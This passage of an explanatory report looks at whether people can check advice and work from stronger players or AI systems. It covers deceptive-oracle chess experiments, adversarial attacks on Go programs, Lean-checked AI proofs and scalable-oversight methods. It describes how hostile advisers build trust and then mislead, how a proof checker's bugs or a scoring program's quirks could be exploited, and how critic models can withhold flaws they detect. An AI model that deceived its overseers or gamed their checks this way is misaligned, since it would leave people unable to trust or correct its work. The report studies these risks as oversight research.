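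| Park, engine-equal positions | Not tested | Not tested; an accurate evaluation did not predict equal results | Not tested |
| Hamade and colleagues, mixed teams | Built into the rules | Yes, by a model of human players | Not tested |
| Yang, club players | Sometimes | Unclear, with eight players and no comparison group | Little sign of it |
| Poulidis, chess-club students | Made easier by solutions on request | Yes, especially with automatic tips alone | Not shown by the gains alone |

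Researchers could test understanding better by changing one detail of a position and asking players what difference it makes. In the bishop puzzle, they could show a player two versions of the position, one with Black's pawn on h6 and one with it on h7, and ask in which version the queen sacrifice works and why. A player who had only learned to expect surprising moves might recommend the sacrifice both times.

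## Chess advice from someone who may be lying

Grandmasters who study AlphaZero's moves can assume that its training rewarded winning. A player has a harder problem if the adviser is much stronger and may want the player to lose. A strange suggestion could be a good move or a trap, and the player may not be good enough to tell which.

### Friendly and hostile oracles

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposes having people play chess with advice that may be deceptive, as practice for taking advice from superhuman AI. The advice would come from oracles, which are AI systems that can only exchange messages with people. Each player would be randomly assigned an oracle trained either to help them win or to make them lose. Players would know the odds of getting each kind, and hostile oracles would be common enough that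 always following the advice would be worse than always ignoring it.

Training would need millions of games, so an AI system would play the advised player at first, and people would take over later. The advised player would choose a move before seeing the advice, and could then only keep that move or switch to one the oracle had suggested. This would show when advice changed a decision. The researchers also wanted to know how likely a friendly oracle must be before players benefit from listening. If players did best to ignore every oracle whenever that chance fell below 40%, the prospects for using superhuman advice would be worse than if the threshold were 20%.

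A hostile oracle cannot suggest obvious blunders, because the player would stop listening. It also cannot give good advice for too long, because the player might reach a position they can win without further help. A friendly oracle also risks being ignored, because the best move may look suspicious.

Miller and colleagues use a game about doors to illustrate the value of a good record. In a version with some figures added, a player must open two doors out of thousands. One hides $100, another $10, and the rest nothing. An oracle, which may be hostile, suggests a door before each choice. A hostile oracle would never reveal the $100, because it would then have only $10 left to withhold. A player who finds $100 behind the first door can therefore trust the second suggestion.

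Now suppose another door costs the player $1,000 if it is opened second. A hostile oracle does best to reveal the $100 and then recommend that door, so the perfect record that proved honesty in the first game is nearly worthless as evidence here. After a good first suggestion, following the second one pays only if the chance that the oracle is hostile is below about 1%, because the player stands to gain $10 or lose $1,000.

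### Two games of Deception Chess

In October 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, suggested a test in which a weak chess player would get advice from three stronger human players, two of whom were lying. He wanted to know whether people could have AI systems do safety research for them when they didn't know which systems to believe. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023), posted on the forum LessWrong that November, describes the first game. The series ended after a second game.

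The opponent was meant to be strong enough to beat the player reliably but weak enough to lose to the advisers. Everyone except the opponent talked in a shared online chat. The advisers could not use chess engines, because they were supposed to explain their own reasoning. Each game had a three-hour limit.

In the first game, the player was rated roughly 800 to 900 and the best advisers roughly 1500 to 1600. The opponent was Komodo 12, a chess program rated an estimated 1200 to 1300. Zane was the honest adviser. The two liars gave mostly good advice in the first half to earn trust. On move 17, one of them proposed advancing a pawn to d6, which was White's first big mistake, and nobody objected much. On move 21, Zane recommended queen to d5. The other liar warned that the queen might get trapped there, and the player chose d3 instead, which was the best move.

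Komodo then gave away a pawn. On move 30 the honest adviser suggested a sacrifice that led to a simple winning endgame, but the player declined it because it looked too suspicious. White won anyway, and the liars conceded. Zane took the result as a hopeful sign that people could discern the truth. But the player had not discerned it, and afterwards thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser.

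The player in the second game was new to chess and sometimes misread the notation. The advisers were all rated about 1900 on Chess.com, and the opponent, Komodo 10, was officially rated 1400 there, which is probably too high. On move 17 the honest adviser wanted to trade queens, but the player followed the liars. On move 22 a liar suggested capturing a rook with a knight that had been protecting the player's queen. The honest adviser called this a horrible blunder. The player, short of time, took the rook at once, lost the queen on the next move and was checkmated 11 moves later.

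Afterwards, this player was sure that the adviser who recommended the losing move had been lying, but the player had thought there was only one liar. It is unclear whether they became sure before or after losing the queen.

Two games, one won and one lost, are far too few to estimate how often a player would win under these rules. Even if the games had been alike, the result would be consistent with any true winning rate between about 1% and 99%. Nobody measured how the players would have done without advisers. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 400 points below the opponent is expected to score about 9%, so the first win suggests that the advice helped. But the ratings were guesses, and Komodo made some poor moves. The second player was less experienced, faced a wider gap in skill and was short of time, so the loss cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

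### Playing the argument out

Readers of the games pointed out a weakness in the design. If advisers disagree about a move and have enough time, they can play the game out from that position, and the player can copy whoever wins. A liar can win such a contest only by finding good moves, which the player can then use. The organiser wanted to forbid playing positions out because nobody could safely test a plan for controlling a dangerous AI system before using it. But a rule against it is hard to write, because an adviser who says "if the knight takes, your queen comes to d6 and wins" is already playing out part of the game. One proposed remedy was to let each adviser make a single recommendation and answer a single question.

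That would leave the player with little evidence, since a single move reveals little about the strength of whoever suggested it. One commenter made a rough estimate. Chess ratings run from about 800 to 3500, and results distinguish players reasonably well when they are 300 points apart, which gives about ten levels of skill. If a game were the sum of 30 independent and equally important moves, one move would distinguish players only 1/√30 (about 0.18) times as well as a whole game, reducing the ten levels to fewer than two.

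Real games are less even than that. On most turns several moves are about equally good, and then one turn decides the result, as move 22 did in the second game. A player might learn nothing about an adviser's honesty for 20 moves and discover it only on the next, when it is too late to use that knowledge.

*AI debate*, a related exercise on the same forum, limited each debate to a single position. Its organiser wrote both sides of the argument for two imaginary AI systems, one truthful and one deceptive, and asked readers which move they would play. In the first debate, three readers, including one rated 2100 by the US Chess Federation, all chose the worse move. This result shows little because, as the organiser admitted, the two moves were close in strength.

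The second debate was a better test because an engine put White about two pawns ahead after the honest suggestion and two pawns behind after the deceptive one. A reader rated around 1450 on Chess.com questioned both sides at length, then trusted the deceptive one with 75% confidence. The reader had prepared questions to catch a liar, but never asked the honest side about the pawn capture that refuted the deceptive suggestion, which the deceptive side had already argued would fail. Even after studying the engine's analysis six moves deep for each side, the reader could not see why Black was winning.

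### Tournament players who ignored good advice

A player who distrusts every adviser avoids being deceived but also rejects useful advice. In *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025) measured this rejection of useful advice in an experiment with 102 tournament players in Lebanon, in which no adviser was trying to deceive anyone.

Each player judged whether White or Black had a slight or a large advantage in 20 positions from past games. The correct answers came from engines. Players had eight minutes for ten positions, then saw another person's answers and had four minutes to revise their own. The researchers drew one of each player's 40 answers at random and paid $10 if it was right.

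One adviser was an International Master rated 2335, well above everyone in the experiment, who got 75% of the positions right. The other played only for fun and got 15%, which is worse than guessing. Some players knew which adviser they had, while the rest knew only that the two were equally likely.

| | Weaker half of players | Stronger half |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing the master's answers | 32.9% | 41.2% |
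| Correct after seeing them | 42.5% | 50.8% |
| Further gain they missed (percentage points) | 30.0 | 22.0 |
| Kept their own answer when they knew the master disagreed | 46.8% | 52.5% |

Both groups improved by 9.6 points, so good advice did not narrow the gap between them. The weaker players lost more by ignoring advice, even though they ignored it slightly less often, because their own answers were worse. The "further gain" overstates how foolish the players' choices were, because it assumes they knew how accurate they and their advisers were, when they had seen only the master's rating. But all of them should have inferred from a rating of 2335 that the master was more likely to be right.

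Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that players could tell good advice from bad when they did not know who had given it. Players would still have done better to follow it more often, because an unknown adviser was right 45% of the time on average, while before advice the weaker players were right 31.2% of the time and the stronger ones 41.8%. If the bad adviser had been a liar who was always wrong, the average would have been 37.5%, and always following the advice would have helped the weaker players but hurt the stronger ones.

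These figures hold only because every answer was worth the same. In a game, a liar can give good advice on 20 quiet moves and then recommend one that loses the queen. The experiment also gave players answers without reasons or anyone to question, so it does not show how they would have responded to an argument.

### How a program found a hole in superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Programs have been stronger than any professional since the late 2010s. KataGo, the strongest publicly available one, came out in 2019, and professionals and amateurs used it for years to practise against and to analyse games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues used automated search to find a weakness in KataGo that, as far as is known, none of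 these players had exploited.

The researchers trained a second program against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, but while planning it could use KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. It first learned to win by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers blocked that strategy and trained the program again.

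The new program let KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then surrounded KataGo's ring. KataGo had many chances to save the ring but did not take them. Its estimate of its winning chances typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

In these original tests, the attacking program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is far beyond human strength. When KataGo searched 10 million steps, which could take over an hour per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker was otherwise a poor Go player and lost to amateurs.

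Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the research team, studied the game records and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. The attacking program, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against another program, Leela Zero, but Pelrine, who understood the idea and could adapt it, beat Leela Zero too. Other people later used the attack against several more programs.

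### Repairs that did not hold

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The original attack soon stopped working, and one later version of KataGo won all 50 test games against it. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacking program further, it won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 steps.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences. The first was KataGo's continued training on such positions. The second alternated nine rounds of attack and defence. The third was a new Go program built on a transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type was the cause of the weakness. Newly trained attacks beat all three.

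| Defence | New attack | Search steps per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 version) | KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024 version) | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A long ring, found by a separate search | 512 | 81% |
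| Transformer network | A ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The long-ring attack won only 4% of games once the defender searched 4,096 steps. But four of the five attacks used the same basic idea as the original, and people find all the ring variants about equally easy to defend against.

KataGo's training has continued into 2026, and a recent release added support for transformers, so these win rates may no longer describe the current version. Neither change is known to fix the weakness, since more training of this kind and a transformer both failed to fix it in 2024. Shin Jinseo, the leading professional, beat KataGo 2–1 in 2026 with a two-stone head start, but apparently by ordinary play, so the match did not test the weakness. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) says that he also received a time advantage, because people can no longer compete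 with the best programs on even terms.

### Is an exposed flaw easy to confirm?

Evidence from Go strongly supports Christiano's view that people can confirm a flaw once someone has pointed it out. KataGo's flaw had survived years of expert use, and finding it took about six years' worth of computing on a single graphics processor. After that, anyone could watch KataGo lose the ring, and a strong player could repeat the trick, without trusting the researchers' account of why it worked. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes one of the newer attacks as difficult for people to learn, but anyone can still easily confirm from the game records that it beat its targets.

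The chess cases are less encouraging. The beginner could easily have confirmed that the queen would be lost, since White needed only one move to take it, but did not stop to look. In *AI debate*, the reader accepted that the chosen move was bad because an engine scored it badly, but still could not see why. If that score had come only from another adviser who might be lying, the reader would have been no better off. A flaw is easy to confirm when its consequences play out quickly and are plain at the end, but in chess the consequences of many flaws take a long time to play out and are hard to judge even then.

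Confirming a repair is much harder in both games. KataGo won 50 straight games against the old attack, which showed that this attack no longer worked well, but the next search found another. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for ways to find attacks with less computation, so that a program can train against many more of them before anyone relies on it.

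## Proofs and algorithms found by AI and checked by people and software

Tests cover only the cases somebody tries, so KataGo could win 50 straight games against an old attack and still be vulnerable to the next one. A mathematical proof covers every case, and if it is formal, software can check each step, so people can confirm it without following the argument. In 2026, people confirmed proofs this way that were too long for anyone to read.

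### What Lean checks

Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. A user states a theorem and writes its proof in Lean's language, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms or earlier steps under fixed rules. For example, "B" follows from "A" and "if A then B". Proofs can also cite Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

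A small part of Lean, called the kernel, determines whether a proof is valid by checking each step. If the axioms are true and every step preserves truth, the last line is true, however long the proof is. A longer proof takes the kernel more time but needs no new rules. It also doesn't matter how the proof was found. An AI system can guess wildly, because the kernel will reject any step that doesn't follow.

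The kernel itself can have bugs. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that few serious ones turned up for years, but that AI models became very good at finding them in 2026. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner had not seen one try without being asked. Users can protect themselves by running the same proof through several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also created con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem, assuming standard set theory is sound. People still have to trust the computer that runs con-leche and the software that checked this formal proof.

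Formal proofs used to take a lot of work to write. Hales says the one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the company's AI model Claude produced a 13-million-line formal proof of that theorem in 11 days. When the mathematician Kevin Buzzard tried to check it, his computer ran out of memory, and he would not vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores.

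### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The kernel cannot tell whether a formal statement says what people meant. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In other words, for every such number n there are p and q such that

p is prime **and** q is prime **and** p + q = n.

Suppose somebody writes this instead:

**if** p is prime and q is prime, **then** p + q = n.

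This version has a one-line proof using p = q = 4. Since 4 is not prime, the "if" part is false, which makes the whole statement true. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the proof has nothing to do with Goldbach's conjecture. The two versions differ by one symbol in Lean.

Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a faulty version that asks for natural numbers instead. In Lean these include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it. Nobody could prove this version, but an AI system asked to prove or disprove it could correctly disprove it.

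A Lean expert would catch both mistakes quickly, but some statements are far longer. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The definitions needed just to state the theorem take about 5,600 lines. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most irregular groups, and wrote that the strongest evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had proved it. The proof is good evidence against mistakes that make the statement false, because a false statement has no proof, but it is no evidence against mistakes that make the statement easier to prove. If one definition accidentally let in too many groups, for example, the theorem would be weaker and could still have a valid proof.

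A formal theorem may also be correct but differ from the paper's main theorem. Buzzard examined OpenAI's release of hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026 and found that in about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code did not state the main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, which dates from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the main result.

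### Faster algorithms for two old problems

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to 0. For the list −7, 1, 2, 5, 9, the answer is yes, because −7 + 2 + 5 = 0. The textbook method sorts the list, then takes each number in turn and looks for two others that bring the total to 0. It searches by moving one pointer up from the smallest number and another down from the largest. For a list of n numbers, each search takes about n steps, so the whole method takes about n².

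The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every pair of places in a network. For each place in turn, the textbook method checks whether going through it shortens the route between every other pair. With n places, this takes about n³ steps.

For decades nobody lowered either exponent, and many researchers adopted the hypothesis that nobody could. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), which published a draft written about two years earlier, gave as reasons that many people had tried and failed and that the author simply believed it. The hypotheses were claims about every possible algorithm, and most of the evidence for them was that people had not found a better one.

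*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes both conjectures with one new algorithm, which solves 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and shortest paths in about n^2.9995. The improvement is too small to matter in practice. Even ignoring the algorithm's enormous constant factors, the lower exponent would halve the work for 3SUM only on lists of about 10^376 numbers. But researchers had shown that dozens of other problems were equivalent to one of these two, and all of those now have faster algorithms too. Researchers had shown only that some other problems were at least as hard as one of the two, and this is no longer evidence that those problems are difficult.

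The algorithm works on a simpler problem. Suppose N people each tick some of D hobbies on a form, and we want to know how many hobbies certain pairs of people share. Comparing two forms takes D steps, so comparing N²/√D pairs takes N²√D steps. Fast matrix multiplication can count the shared hobbies for all N² pairs in slightly more than N² steps, but most of those counts are unwanted. The new algorithm starts from a 1982 matrix method that splits the calculation into a branching tree, and skips branches that are used only for unwanted pairs. It needs about N²/D^0.063 steps. The theorem requires N to be at least D^18, so ten hobbies would require at least 10^18 people.

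Earlier researchers had shown how to convert 3SUM and shortest paths into the hobby problem. They meant this as evidence that the hobby problem was hard, but it also means that a fast solution to the hobby problem gives fast solutions to the other two.

As far as anyone knows, 3SUM is also easier to check than to solve. Three numbers are enough to prove a "yes" answer. Alman and Vassilevska Williams cite a result showing that a checker given a suitable proof can confirm a "no" for n numbers in about n^1.5 steps. For a million numbers, checking would take roughly a billion steps, while solving would take nearly a trillion.

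### How two experts reworked the proof

An Anthropic employee asked an internal Claude model to verify and improve some cryptographic methods that rely on a problem being hard to solve. The model instead found a faster way to solve that problem. It wrote 16 million tokens (word fragments) without human input.

Anthropic showed the algorithm to Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams in September 2026. The proof contained derivations of results that could have been cited, used unnecessary algebra, lacked many references and covered only an algorithm that made random choices. The two researchers removed the unnecessary steps, added the references, made the algorithm work without randomness, and rewrote the argument so that non-specialists could follow it. They also strengthened the result so that the program can prepare its data before anyone specifies which pairs to ask about. They left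 out variants with slightly better exponents because they were much more complicated.

After the paper was finished, an Anthropic model produced a formal proof of the main results, which Lean accepted. The theorem therefore has both an explanation people can read and a check that doesn't depend on how carefully they read it.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams were unusually well prepared to understand this proof. Vassilevska Williams had believed since 2019 that some related conjectures were false, and had a plan for refuting them. Shyan Akmal, a doctoral student, tried the plan with several matrix identities and wrote up the failed attempts by March 2023. Claude's proof used the same plan with a different identity.

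Vassilevska Williams later gave Akmal's notes, the 1982 paper and the conjectures to two publicly available Claude models. Each refuted the conjectures in under half an hour, and a second prompt led each to the key algorithm within about 45 minutes. Without the notes, both models failed in all three attempts. Each model had only one run with the notes, but the results suggest the experts had been very close to the proof. Their success in improving it is therefore weak evidence of how well people could understand a proof based on ideas they had never tried.

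### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann formulated the hypothesis that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, consisting of about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people announce proofs of the hypothesis every year and almost all are wrong.

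The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis passed its checks in about a day. Lean's developers and users certified it by answering four questions that Buzzard had set out eight days earlier (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what people mean? | Yes. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
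| Does the code compile? | Yes. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Yes. Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file containing Mathlib's statement |
| Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug? | Valid. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it, including two with formal proofs of their own reliability |

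The formal statement, only a couple of lines long, is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither one of the known zeros nor 1, then s has real part 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) recorded the time and computing power used to check the proof. The exported proof fills about 62 gigabytes. One independent checker accepted it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. An older version of con-leche could neither accept nor reject the proof because it did not support one type of definition in it. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out the simplest way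 to cheat, adding the hypothesis itself as an axiom. Sutherland ran these checks with the help of a Claude coding tool, but anyone with a large enough computer can repeat them without it.

Alpöge and Claude took months to find the proof, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Checking the proof therefore took far less work than finding it.

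Understanding the Riemann proof will take much longer. Alpöge did not publish the written versions, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard's comment that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists that day's new results from best understood to least, with the Riemann proof last.

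On 25 November Anthropic released a more readable edition, which Claude had helped to write. It has about 478,000 lines, while the version that volunteers had trimmed by then was 29 times as long. The new edition is still roughly as long as the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which people wouldn't read to learn about spheres. Paul-Olivier Dehaye, who once did research on the zeta function, writes in *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (2026) that more than 2,000 further changes over the next two days hardly shortened it. He still doesn't find the proof elegant.

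On the day Alpöge's proof appeared, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page, human-written draft of another proof, by Alessandro Masullo. Torres reports that readers using AI models reported problems with it within hours. Readers could follow Masullo's argument but had to look for errors in it. They don't need to do that for Alpöge's proof, though they can't yet follow its argument.

Mathematicians can already rely on the theorem and on the many results that assume it, but they cannot easily adapt ideas they don't understand to other problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for a proof, still lists the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication and at least two years of scrutiny, according to 科学网's *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), a Chinese news report. Tao has argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first and more for digesting results,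 until each has been "given its right proof rather than its first proof".

### What a theorem means for encryption in use

Lattice cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, protects data with hard math problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on results found by an internal Claude model. The Record (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes a new attack and three support the security of some kinds of lattice system. The proof-checking software Lean has checked the proofs, so the theorems hold. The proofs do not settle whether anyone should stop using a particular encryption standard.

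The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about structured lattices, which have a repeating pattern that keeps keys short. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, so the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size n but far more slowly than 2ⁿ. If it took n^(log₂ n) steps, for example, a problem of size 1,024 would take 2^100 steps, too many for any foreseeable computer. With half that exponent, it would take 2^50 steps, which an ordinary supercomputer could manage. Both growth rates are quasi-polynomial, so an engineer can't tell from the term alone whether a system of that size is safe. Its safety also depends on whether it uses the same kind of problem as the theorem, and on how large a quantum computer the attack would need.

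In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards based on lattices. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to encryption that resists quantum computers. NIST, which sets the standards, said on 3 December that it remained confident in them. Unlike the result of checking the theorems in Lean, the panel's judgement could change if somebody finds a better attack.

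The favourable papers also need interpretation. A security proof usually shows that breaking a system is at least as hard as solving a problem that people believe is hard. Claude found the 3SUM algorithm while working on cryptographic methods that depended on such a belief.

### Algorithms that a program can score

AI systems also search for algorithms without proving anything about them. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is an evolutionary search that uses language models to edit programs. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores programs. The system gives a language model some of the best programs so far, the model proposes an edit, and the evaluator scores the result. Random mutations seldom improve a long program, but a model trained on code can propose sensible edits.

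AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids of numbers, that uses 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. The schoolbook method needs 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49. The new method has to give the right answer for infinitely many pairs of matrices, but it is a formula, so people can verify it for all of them by checking that 4,096 coefficients match their known values. Each coefficient is a sum of 48 products, so a laptop can check them all in an instant.

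This evaluator has no flaws for the search to exploit, but other evaluators are less exact. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres, using a simulator based on past workloads. The rule could have scored well by exploiting a quirk of the simulator, as happened in many earlier evolutionary searches. But it was short enough for engineers to read, and Google reports that in use it has recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

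An evaluator also cannot show that no better algorithm exists. For large matrices, researchers compare methods by the exponent of n in the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) recounts that a Google DeepMind optimiser lowered the best known exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177 in August 2026. About two months later, OpenAI lowered it to 2.25. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that OpenAI then proved 2.25 optimal. A search that scores one candidate at a time could have beaten the August record, but it could not have proved that 2.25 is optimal.

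### Security proofs for 123 software libraries

Formal proof can also cover ordinary software, though it used to be too slow for most of it. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project with a partner, Theorem, in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. In some cases Claude found bugs that made a property false, and it had to patch them before it could prove the property.

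One result shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V, an open processor design, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A memory error occurs when a program reads or writes memory it should not touch, and attackers often exploit such errors. The result does not rule out programs that return the wrong answer or never finish.

The result is also limited to the test programs. Another program that uses the library might call it in a way the test programs never do, for example by passing it memory that the program has already released. "Single-threaded" means that the program does one thing at a time. If two threads ran at once, one could release memory while the other was still reading it, and the proof does not rule that out.

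The proof covers every input within the size limit. If the limit were 64 bytes, there would be 2^512 inputs of the full length, or about 10^154, and testing could cover only a negligible share of them. But the proof would not cover an input of 65 bytes, which an attacker could choose to send. A programmer can make the program reject longer inputs, but first has to read the formal statement closely enough to notice the limit.

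## Methods for overseeing AI work that people could not have produced

Software can check a formal proof that nobody has read, but most of the work people want from AI has no formal statement to check it against. No program can confirm that a research plan is sound or that a contract protects the client. People have to judge such work themselves, and researchers disagree about whether people will still be able to do so once AI systems are far more capable than they are.

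### Leike's case and Yudkowsky's

Jan Leike made the optimistic case in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), while working on alignment at OpenAI. He wanted to build an AI system just capable enough to do alignment research, so that people could spend their time evaluating the research instead of producing it. The plan works only if evaluation is easier than generation.

Leike thinks many kinds of work are easier to evaluate than to produce, including sport, smartphones, most jobs and academic papers. His figures for papers come from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet review committees made the same decision on 77% of papers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would still agree 62.5% of the time. Committees can also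 agree because the same polished but empty paper impressed both.

Leike also names exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Buyers of dietary supplements cannot test them without a laboratory, and poor products are often widespread. He accepts that work from an adversarial producer may be much harder to evaluate. If people won't risk running a program before reviewing it, writing a new one may be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

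Eliezer Yudkowsky argued the opposite in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on the website of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. He considers AI systems capable enough to protect the world from other dangerous AI. He argues that people understand the world too poorly to predict the results of such a system's plan by reading it. The plan would also have to use things that the system had worked out and people had not, since otherwise people could have made it themselves. And if the system might deceive its overseers, good behaviour under inspection proves little. He concludes that no output can be both powerful enough for the task and safe for people to check.

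People can sometimes check work they could not have produced. Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, but Lean's users checked Claude's proof in about a day. In 2022 Leike gave a theorem-proving system as a hypothetical example of AI that would be both useful and fairly safe, and such systems now exist. But Yudkowsky's argument is about plans, and Lean cannot check whether a plan will turn out well. Alignment research includes both theorems and plans, and *video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* stresses that some parts of this research seem easier to evaluate than others.

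Leike would use AI research piece by piece and discard whatever people could not rigorously evaluate, so his plan does not need a single output that saves the world. This is safer, but it wastes the system's best ideas if people cannot evaluate them. Aaron Scher, in *Note on something from the superalignment section*, distinguishes the claim that AI research will be somewhat easier to evaluate than to produce from the claim that it will be easy enough to evaluate to make a real difference to automation. Leike's examples support the first claim much better than the second.

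Leike also argues that if nobody could recognise good alignment research, human researchers would be stuck too, because whoever solved the problem could not convince anyone else. This argument is persuasive for colleagues who want others to find their mistakes, but it applies less well to an adversarial producer, the case that also divided Wentworth and Christiano. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Leike saying alignment work is still "on easy mode" because models are not really superhuman yet. Models have since surpassed people in parts of mathematics, where Lean can check the results.

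### Critiques, small steps and readable answers

A critique model points to a specific flaw, which the checker can verify as evidence that the work is faulty. In an early OpenAI experiment that Leike describes, people found 50% more flaws with a model's critiques than without them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that critics also invent problems. They cite a finding that larger models are better critics but also produce work that is harder to criticise.

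If a critic reports no flaws, the checker needs to know whether it detected any that it left out. OpenAI's researchers estimated this by training a model to classify answers as flawed or sound, then comparing its classifications with the flaws it described when asked for a critique. A large gap between the two would mean that the model could detect many flaws it did not report. The gap was small, but it did not shrink as models got larger.

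Decomposition replaces one large question with many small ones whose answers a person can check. For example, a person may be unable to judge a 10,000-line program written by an AI system as a whole, but can ask one assistant to list every place where the program accepts outside data, and ask another what happens at each place if the data is too long. In recursive reward modelling, the method Leike favoured, developers train assistants on people's evaluations of small tasks like these, then use the assistants to help people evaluate larger ones.

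Splitting a large question into small ones fails if no set of small questions settles the large one. Leike discusses an imagined AI system that predicts very accurately how a drug will affect the body but cannot explain why. AI assistants of similar ability could not help people tell whether the drug was safe, and clinical trials would miss side effects that took many years to appear.

Developers can also train a system to give answers that a weaker checker can follow. In work from 2024 that Elasky and colleagues describe, Kirchner and others trained models to write solutions that a small model could evaluate. The readable solution serves as a witness. However, this training rewards readable reasoning rather than true conclusions, so the method still depends on the checker noticing when a clear argument is wrong.

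### How a debate narrows a dispute

In debate, two copies of an AI system argue for opposite answers before a less capable judge. Each copy has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge may have to settle only the point on which they disagree.

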